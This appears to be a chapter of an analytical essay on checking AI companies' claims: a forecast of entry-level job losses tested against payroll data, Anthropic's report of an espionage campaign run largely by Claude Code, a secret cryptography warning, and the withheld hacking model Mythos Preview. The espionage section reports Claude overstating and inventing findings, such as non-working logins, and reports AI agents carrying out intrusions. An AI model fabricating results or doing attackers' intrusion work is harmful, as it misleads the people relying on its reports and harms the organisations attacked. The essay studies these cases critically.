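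## The forecast that AI would soon remove half of entry-level office jobs

The best-known forecast of job losses from AI came from Dario Amodei. On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his view that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. Job forecasts are easier to check than claims that chatbots help novices produce viruses, which researchers had to build a special trial to test, because governments already count employed and unemployed people every month.

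The wording of the forecast is Axios's paraphrase. In his own words, Amodei described one possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He said AI companies had a duty to be honest about what was coming, and the first step was to warn people. He had spent the same day on stage promoting Anthropic's new models, which immediately raised the suspicion that such warnings also serve as advertising.

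### What can be checked before 2030

The forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030, and nothing like it has happened so far. US unemployment was about 4.2% when Amodei spoke and 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). This counts against the forecast if "one to five years" meant that one year was a serious possibility. The later dates remain open, and because the claim was only that AI "could" do this, even 4% unemployment in June 2030 would not strictly refute it.

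It is possible to say how much would have to change. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so going from 4% to 10% means roughly 10.2 million more unemployed. From December 2026 to May 2030 there are 42 months:

10,200,000 / 42 ≈ 243,000 more unemployed people every month

Recessions have been worse than that for short periods, but this one would have to last three and a half years just to reach the bottom of Amodei's range.

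The forecast's two parts, the loss of half of entry-level office jobs and unemployment of 10% to 20%, also differ greatly in size. In the payroll data described below, workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the total, and about 57% of them were in the occupations most exposed to AI. If half of those jobs vanished and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise by less than three percentage points (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.5 ≈ 0.029). This estimate is rough because older people hold entry-level jobs too. But unemployment of 10% to 20% would almost certainly also require heavy job losses among experienced workers, who seem to be doing fine.

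For the same reason, a 4.0% unemployment rate is weak evidence about entry-level jobs. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed, and one who stops looking for work and goes back to university doesn't count as unemployed. Testing that part of the forecast requires employment data broken down by both age and occupation.

### What happened to young workers

The most detailed data come from ADP, a US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do and divided them into five groups.

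Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would now stand at 1.10 times their starting level instead of 0.89:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment among less experienced workers is 19% below where it would have been, while experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

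The first version of the study, from August 2025, gave a headline figure of 13%, using a different calculation that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Measured the new way, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. Young workers in exposed jobs therefore fell behind at about 6% a year up to that point and about 5% a year afterwards. At the average pace since 2022, the gap would reach one half in about 2034. Amodei expected the losses to accelerate, and they still may, but these data show no acceleration up to June 2026.

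It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and they tested several other explanations. Rising interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and a slump confined to technology firms doesn't explain it either. Remote work explains little of it in their data, but Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained much more.

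Education is harder to account for. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9 and was only marginally significant. Half the apparent effect may reflect the pandemic's disruption of graduates' studies rather than AI. Alternatively, AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study was trying to measure. The payroll data can't show how much each explanation contributes.

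Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was due anyway. By November 2022, they had already fallen back to about their 2018–2019 position relative to other jobs. A return to normal should have ended there, but they kept falling for more than three years.

ADP's clients are larger than average and have more staff in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points, in professional, information and financial services, which include many of the jobs Amodei had in mind. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate for young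 Americans in general, but more believable for young office workers.

France shows a similar pattern. A study for the country's central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, combined administrative records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the main numbers for workers aged 21 to 29, from November 2022 to March 2026:

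| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | down 28% | down 7.5% |
| Permanent contracts ending | down 23% | down 6% |

The fall in exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. Far fewer young people were also leaving their jobs, which left firms with fewer vacancies to fill, so the drop in hiring does not mean that 75,000 jobs were lost. Total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. The study is more consistent with a labour market where fewer people are being hired or leaving, which makes it somewhat harder to enter, than with one where firms are cutting staff.

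The American data also point to hiring rather than dismissals. Departures fell in both exposed and less exposed jobs, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised them.

Statistics Canada was more sceptical, finding little evidence that AI explains the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). That is a good reason to doubt that AI is the main cause. AI could still have had a smaller effect on top of a general slump. The French figures suggest roughly this, since hiring in France also fell in the least exposed occupations.

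Anthropic's own economists have not found the predicted unemployment either. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Amodei repeated his warning in January, but by May he was changing his account of what AI would do to jobs, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. McCrory's finding makes the forecast harder to defend as a description of something already under way, though it doesn't contradict the forecast, which runs to 2030. It is to Anthropic's credit that an employee could publish the finding.

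Unemployment might stay low while models improve quickly, partly because of the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe and partly because lower prices can increase demand. If AI halves the cost of a piece of legal work, clients may buy the same amount and need fewer lawyers, or buy three times as much and need more. DG Trésor, the French treasury, considers the net effect on employment still uncertain for this reason (*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, 2026). In a central bank survey of some 7,000 French firms, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over three years, much milder than Amodei's forecast. Employers may be poor forecasters of a technology that is changing this fast, but their expectations matter because they will do the hiring.

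### Why employers' explanations are weak evidence

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. If those attributions are correct, AI accounts for about 0.3% of layoffs. Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, though a laid-off copywriter couldn't easily move into one of those jobs.

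The count could be too high. An executive who has to cut staff because sales are poor or the company hired too many people in 2021 would much rather tell investors that AI is making the company more efficient. DG Trésor notes that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. Some cuts are hard for even an honest employer to classify. If a software company dismisses 500 people to help pay for data centres, AI is part of the reason, but AI is not doing their work.

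The count could just as easily be too low. Companies may avoid blaming AI for layoffs because doing so invites bad publicity and frightens the remaining staff. The count also leaves out jobs that companies never advertise, which is a larger omission. When a manager leaves a junior post empty because the rest of the team now uses a chatbot, nobody is laid off, and the payroll studies suggest that most of the change is happening this way.

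Amazon's statements in October 2025 show why it is hard to count layoffs caused by AI. When the company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, it told staff that AI was a transformative technology that required a leaner organisation. Within days, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least for now, and had more to do with the company's culture. A count of AI layoffs could reasonably include all of these cuts or none of them.

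### Testing the claim without the company's help

Sceptics and believers alike can look up the unemployment rate without Anthropic's permission, whereas outsiders could not test GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding it and cannot inspect Hubinger's reasons for his 10%. In *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026), published on 4 December, Statistics Canada reported unemployment at 6.4%, down 0.3 points in a month.

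Official statistics are less useful for the entry-level half of the claim. The monthly US household survey interviews too few people to track groups as narrow as 23-year-old accountants, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found its results very noisy at that level of detail. The ADP payroll records they used are much better, but other researchers can't freely download them, and ADP may review the paper to protect confidential information. However, the Stanford team publishes monthly results by occupation and offers its code on request. A Census Bureau working paper by Tucker provides a more independent check. It used government administrative data and found a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.

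AI companies have data that governments lack on what people ask the models to do. Anthropic publishes some of it in its Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in each occupation and separates use that replaces a person's work from use that assists it. Amodei told Axios that he hoped other companies would share similar data. Microsoft researchers have since built a measure from conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used both this measure and Anthropic's index.

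A comparison of occupations using the Anthropic data held overall AI use and use that assists workers constant. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had grown about 10 percentage points less where the share of use that replaces work was one standard deviation higher. The difference shrank steadily with age, and assisting use was not associated with a similar shortfall. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI is responsible for part of the gap.

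But usage data cannot show that anyone lost a job. Claude's users are not a random sample of workers, Claude sorts the conversations, and Anthropic chooses what to release. In the data, a student who asks for help with a spreadsheet looks much like an accountant who does. The index is best suited to checking a different prediction from the same interview, in which Amodei said companies would move from using AI to assist workers to using it to replace them in "as little as a couple of years or less". That period ends in mid-2027. The US Census Bureau has also asked firms whether they use AI for tasks that employees used to do, and their answers offer a partial check on Anthropic's figures.

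### Asking employers

In March 2025, New York became the first US state to require employers to say whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason for a mass layoff. They answer in the advance notice that the state's WARN Act requires, and those who answer yes then name the technology. About a year later, Bloomberg reported that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had answered yes.

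Some people in New York may still have lost jobs to automation that year. An employer that answers yes attracts unwelcome attention, and nobody can easily prove that a no is false. The rule also applies only to employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state, and to cuts of at least 25 people, so it misses small firms, gradual reductions and hiring freezes. The answers still have one use. They are formal statements to a government, so if a company has told investors that AI is letting it cut staff but told New York that automation played no part, journalists can compare the two statements and ask which is true.

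A bill in the US Senate, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require more disclosure. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. Every quarter, listed companies and federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off substantially because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained because of it, and how many posts they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results.

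Counting unfilled posts is an improvement, because the payroll studies find the damage there. Counting hires would also let the public see more than the losses. But under the bill, employers would still decide what "substantially" means, so two identical companies could honestly report 10 and 1,000. A post that a company never created is also even harder to audit than a layoff. The totals might show whether employers' accounts were changing, but they would be a poor measure of how many jobs AI had removed.

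The French study suggests that it is better to ask firms how much they use AI than why they hired fewer people. It compared employment at firms that reported heavy AI use with employment elsewhere. Firms have less reason to lie about using AI, and the employment figures come from records they must file anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not make this comparison because ADP had anonymised the firms in their data. One weakness is that companies that adopt AI early may be growing faster, or be in more trouble, than those that don't. A government could reduce that problem by surveying the same firms every year and checking whether their hiring changed after they adopted AI.

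## Two security warnings issued without technical evidence

Anyone can check a forecast about jobs against government statistics. But when an AI company reports that spies have used its model, or that its researchers have found a weakness in the mathematics of encryption, it holds most of the evidence and can argue that publishing it would help attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic warned of a spying campaign, and in December 2026 it and OpenAI jointly warned of weak cryptography. Both times Anthropic announced a conclusion but withheld the details outsiders needed to check it.

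### The spying campaign of 2025

The spying case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention.

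In the same report, Anthropic admitted that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a major discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A company interested only in advertising its model's power would probably have left this out.

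The claim became exaggerated as others repeated it. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, which has some of the best reporting on the case, opened by saying that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. Anthropic had said that the group targeted about 30 and breached a few.

### What the percentage measures

Anthropic based the 80–90% on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At the peak, Claude was carrying out several operations a second, which no person could have typed. That is good evidence that software was running the attack, but Anthropic didn't say whether the percentage was a share of the steps, the hours or the skilled work.

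Readers can estimate Claude's share of the work from two examples in the report. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so Claude's share of the time was between 86% (60 of 70 minutes) and 99% (240 of 242 minutes). Measured by listed steps, Claude did 14 of 16 (88%) in that example and 9 of 11 (82%) in the other.

All these figures leave out the work of building the software framework that ran Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people had done it. Suppose it took 320 hours, and that Claude then spent six hours on each of 30 targets while a person spent 15 minutes on each. Claude's share of the hours is 96% without the building work (180 of 187.5) and 35% with it (180 of 507.5). If the group then reused the framework on 300 targets, the lower figure would rise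 to 82%. The percentage therefore depends heavily on how often attackers can reuse the framework, which is also what makes such a framework dangerous.

Klein also estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. This estimate is more useful than the percentage because it gives a baseline, though he didn't explain how he reached it. Anthropic went further and concluded that groups with less experience and money could now potentially mount attacks on this scale. This case doesn't show that, since the group had the resources and engineers to build the framework.

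### Indicators of compromise

When a security company reports an attack, it normally publishes indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, the domain names they registered and digital fingerprints of their files. Defenders search their own records for these traces, and a match means the same attackers may have been there. Indicators also let outsiders test the report. If another company finds the same addresses in its records on the right dates, the report is more likely to be true.

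Anthropic published no technical indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things" that existing tools could detect, and that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. The Stack quoted a specialist known as djnn, who pointed out that readers couldn't tell which tools the attackers had used, what they had taken or who was at risk. Five weeks earlier, the security company Volexity had released indicators for another suspected Chinese group that it believed was using language models, and explained why it believed so.

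Indicators would have been less conclusive than some critics implied. Attackers change addresses quickly, and fingerprints of widely available tools can't be tied to a particular attacker. A victim's records would also show little about Claude's share of the work, because most of that evidence is in Anthropic's logs. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for material that would have helped more, including sample prompts and code, the model's failures, and how often people had to intervene. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and which ordinary tools could have done. The report doesn't include this information about AI's marginal risk.

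The report also gave no grounds for blaming the Chinese state. Klein later said that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that their targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers also mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose. Office hours are weak evidence, since an impostor can keep them too. The overlap in infrastructure is stronger, but outsiders had no way to examine it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen, though a simpler explanation is that they chose Claude because it did the work well.

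Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta had released open models, so both companies had a commercial interest. Neither interest is evidence about whether the attack took place.

Anthropic's record gave people some reason for doubt. In 2024 its security chief, Jason Clinton, wrote that the company's Opus model could identify complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan then pointed out that in Clinton's example the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Two years later, outside firms reviewing flaws that Claude had found were confirming 94% of them, so Clinton's claim was premature but right about where the models were heading.

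### Reasons for withholding, and what happened next

The critics were right that the public got no indicators, but Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared them with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. He said only that the company hadn't wanted to share them with the general public.

Anthropic may have withheld the indicators because they could identify victims, who often don't want customers to know about an attack. Details of how Anthropic spotted the campaign would help the next group avoid detection, and full prompts would help people copy the attack. Police or intelligence agencies may also have asked for silence while they investigated. These are good reasons to withhold the prompts and detection methods, but weaker reasons to withhold addresses and domain names, which Anthropic could have published without naming the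 victims. The attackers already knew they had been caught, because Anthropic had banned their accounts. But a hospital or small manufacturer without an agreement had no way to search its records for the same intruders.

Others have since issued similar warnings. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* covered a joint statement from June 2026 that put the timeline at months rather than years. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that organisations had only months to prepare. These warnings, which come partly from the same source, repeat the earlier ones without corroborating them.

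The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 is better evidence, and it shows that Anthropic was right in 2025 that AI agents were becoming able to do much of the work of an intrusion. But it can't confirm that Claude did 80–90% of the work in this campaign, or that the Chinese state was behind it.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

The warning of December 2026 concerned public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line and lets a browser check that it has reached the real bank. It depends on mathematical problems believed to be too hard to solve quickly. RSA, the oldest widely used method, depends on factoring large numbers, while elliptic-curve cryptography uses different mathematics and shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer would break both, so NIST, the US standards agency, released "post-quantum" replacements in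 2024.

The public learned about the new weaknesses in stages:

- On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind the replacements. It had first shown the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. This later proved to be a separate matter.
- On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the replacements. With two other agencies, it also announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Eight technology companies backed the call.
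- On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use, and was unrelated to the lattice work, as reported by Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.
- On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

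The government heard first, as a software maker does in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. But no single maker can fix a weakness in mathematics. Everyone who uses the affected method has to switch to another, so they all have to be told something eventually.

The companies and agencies still haven't disclosed the affected algorithms, the methods, the cost of an attack or the dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that they haven't even said whether the discoveries break the affected standards completely or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

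### How weak is "weak"?

For a typical 256-bit elliptic curve, the best published attack using ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that performed a billion billion (10¹⁸) steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. Suppose that a discovery cut the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or to 2⁸⁰:

2¹⁰⁰ / 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 40,000 years

2⁸⁰ / 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 14 days

Cryptographers call a curve broken if an attack takes less effort than the design promised, even if nobody could use the attack to read a message. This makes it hard to interpret a report from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a very common curve, was "broken". Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Schneier himself warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people.

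Officials confused matters further. The NSA's own notice called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat", while the three agencies jointly saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for when to worry:

x + y > z

Here x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the switch to new cryptography will take, and z is how long until someone can carry out the attack. The test works because spies can record encrypted traffic today and read it years later. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. If the switch takes five years, those secrets are in danger unless a working attack is at least 80 years away. Someone who wants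 to keep a shopping history private for two years only needs the attack to be at least seven years away. An attack 20 years away would therefore be urgent for the NSA but of no concern to the shopper.

### Guessing at the secret

With no algorithms named, cryptographers searched the NSA's advisory for hints. Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, noticed in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that it told operators to look for most elliptic curves but not for RSA or two of the larger curves. He inferred that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA had already approved RSA and one of the larger curves in earlier guidance, so Hurst would expect the new advisory to exempt them with or without a discovery.

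People with inside knowledge didn't clear this up. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying his company had been briefed and as telling people to assume RSA was also affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Anyone without a briefing had no good way to choose between these views.

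If Valsorda is right, keeping the names secret achieved little, because attackers can read the advisory as carefully as he did. If he is wrong, the hints misled one of the engineers who most needed accurate information.

Financial markets reacted before anyone had settled the question. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, fell to a two-year low. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by Saturday a US official was telling people they did not have to hoard food. The price changes show that secrecy can itself do harm, but they are not evidence about the mathematics, since most investors were guessing too. Soghoian's main worry is that frightened organisations will replace their cryptography in a hurry, without the years of testing that preceded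 the year 2000 computer fixes, and take important systems down.

The lattice result also caused a fuss, but publication made it much easier to deal with. Outside cryptographers could read the papers, and within days they had judged the result interesting but no threat to anything in use. Bellovin joked that the attack would need a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. Anthropic had also published its findings in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), which described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication carried little risk.

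The December findings affect systems in use, which is a strong reason to keep the methods secret. But companies can prove some things without revealing a method. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The companies wouldn't have to hand over the code. Independent cryptographers could generate a public key, destroy the matching private key, and challenge the companies to sign a message with it. A valid signature would prove that the attack works without revealing how.

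Such a demonstration would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it is possible only if the attack is already practical to run. If the attack took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the companies could have a real and important result but no way to demonstrate it. Green notes that a computer-checked proof can help with attacks that only reduce the effort required, although human experts often still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. The joint statement doesn't include a hash of the findings, a more modest step that would have let others check their content and date later. Anthropic publishes such hashes for software flaws.

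### Who can vouch for a secret?

The two warnings differ most in who backed them up. In 2025 Anthropic said that it had notified victims and the authorities, but its report quoted none of them. If one government agency had examined the break-ins and publicly confirmed the account, that would have answered much of the criticism without exposing any victims. In 2026 American and British agencies confirmed that the discovery was real. The public therefore has better grounds for believing that the cryptographic weaknesses exist than that the spying campaign took place, even though it knows less about the weaknesses.

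How much a confirmation is worth depends on how likely the agency would be to confirm something false. Take a reader who gives an unsupported announcement a 50% chance of being true and thinks a competent, neutral agency would confirm 95% of true findings and 5% of false ones. After a confirmation, the reader's belief should rise to 95%. If the reader suspects that the agency has its own agenda and would confirm half of all false findings, it should rise only to about 66%:

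(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66

Many cryptographers are closer to the second reader. Soghoian writes that much of their community regards the NSA as a malicious actor. In 2006 NIST adopted a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, and withdrew it after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks strengthened suspicions that the NSA had built a secret weakness into it. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the newly reported weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

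That history makes the NSA's warning more believable and its reassurance less so. An agency that intercepts communications benefits when other people use weak cryptography. A warning to stop using it goes against that interest, whereas a reassurance that there is no immediate threat serves it.

The British confirmation adds less than a fully independent one would. Whitehouse said that his agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and he referred questions about its origin to the NSA. Unless British mathematicians checked the work themselves, their confirmation mostly repeats the American one. NIST, the civilian agency most naturally expected to comment, has said little. In its statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's reported results, apparently the lattice papers, and remained confident in the post-quantum standards.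 It did not name any weakened algorithm.

The companies have moved their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive and earns them nothing if the danger is imaginary, so it is further evidence that they believe their warning. People can also act sensibly without trusting anyone completely. Valsorda points out that the NSA, contrary to its earlier advice, now accepts hybrid methods, which combine an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker must break both. Someone who suspects the NSA of favouring a flawed replacement therefore loses little by adopting a hybrid. Hurst and Valsorda agree about what to do next, although they disagree about what the discovery is.

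Amodei has criticised the people who called for extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it. The cryptography statement meets that standard fairly well, because the companies asked for a change that governments had already planned, and agencies that had seen evidence supported the companies. The espionage report meets it less well. Anthropic didn't demand anything extreme, but it told security teams to assume that "a fundamental change has occurred" and to experiment with AI for defence, a product it sells. Anthropic could have defined its percentage and published some indicators at little risk.

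Outsiders may soon have more reason to doubt government corroboration. By Soghoian's account, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography. For any work that continues, it had proposed security clearances and a "first look" at the findings. On 5 December, the companies had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the proposed rules take effect, the NSA will both vouch for such findings and control who may look for them. Soghoian wants independent cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to talk about them. The group that reviewed the lattice papers could do this if the government lets it name the affected algorithms.

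## Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld because of its hacking ability

On 7 April 2026, eight months before the cryptography warning, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public because the model was so good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had to support this claim without telling attackers where the flaws were. The company thought AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It expected others to have similar models before long, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Nine days before the announcement, Axios had reported that Anthropic was privately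 warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026.

Anthropic gave the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of selling it. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The staged release of GPT-2 also gave partners early access, but they could only study the model, not use it to fix software flaws.

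*Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a small group of unauthorised users had access to the model from the day of the announcement. The Next Web reported that Anthropic also widened access itself, adding 150 organisations by early June for a total of about 200 in 15 countries.

### The evidence in April

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, describes how Anthropic tested the model. It discusses only a few of the flaws the model found in detail, because more than 99% were still unfixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line five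 million times without catching it, though Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical.

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but they cautioned that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

The claim about thousands of serious flaws rested on a sample of 198 reports that outside experts had reviewed. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this rate held for the rest, they had over a thousand more critical flaws. That assumption was quite uncertain, because Anthropic sent its most severe findings for review first, and the model may rate borderline cases less accurately than obviously severe ones. The 94.2% confirmation rate that outside firms had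 reported by November supports the claim that the flaws exist, but is weaker evidence of how serious they are.

### How a hash keeps a company honest

Anthropic published hashes for some of the flaws it couldn't describe. The April post had 15. A hash is a short string that doesn't reveal a document's contents but commits Anthropic to them, because changing a single comma would produce a completely different hash.

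One of the 15 hashes was for a way past a smartphone's lock screen. Suppose the phone's maker fixes that flaw in September and Anthropic then publishes its file. Anyone can then compute the file's hash. If it matches the one from April, Anthropic must have had exactly that file in April, and cannot have written it after reading about the fix. To cheat, the company would have needed to prepare two different documents with the same hash. For the formula it used in April, that should take about 2¹¹² attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need:

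2¹¹² / 10¹⁸ ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁵ seconds ≈ 165 million years

Until they are published, though, the files behind the hashes could even be empty, as Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote. The hashes mainly put Anthropic's reputation at stake, since the company promised to replace each one with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A copy of Anthropic's post shows that none of the 15 had been replaced by mid-July, but the deadline had not yet passed for any flaw reported since the announcement.

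A dishonest company could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic has since built a public ledger that makes this harder. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Under Anthropic's rules, a hash stays on the list even if the company withdraws the finding, so readers can count the withdrawals as well as the successes. An independently saved copy of the page is better evidence of when a hash was published than the ledger's date column, because Anthropic takes those dates from its own records and they can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared.

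A perfect system of hashes could prove that Anthropic knew of a flaw in April, but it could not settle the later argument about whether an older or cheaper model would have found the same flaw.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Much of that argument came from treating finding a vulnerability and building an exploit as the same skill. Finding a vulnerability means noticing, for example, that a video program writes to the wrong part of memory when it opens a malformed file. Building an exploit means using that mistake to get something an attacker wants, such as control of the computer. Many flaws are never turned into exploits. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, and Mythos Preview failed to build a working exploit for a flaw it had found in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate.

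Attackers have to find a flaw and exploit it, but defenders can fix one without exploiting it. So if cheaper models can find the same flaws, Mythos Preview added less for defenders than the announcement implied. Withholding it could still have been worthwhile if it was much better than other models at building exploits.

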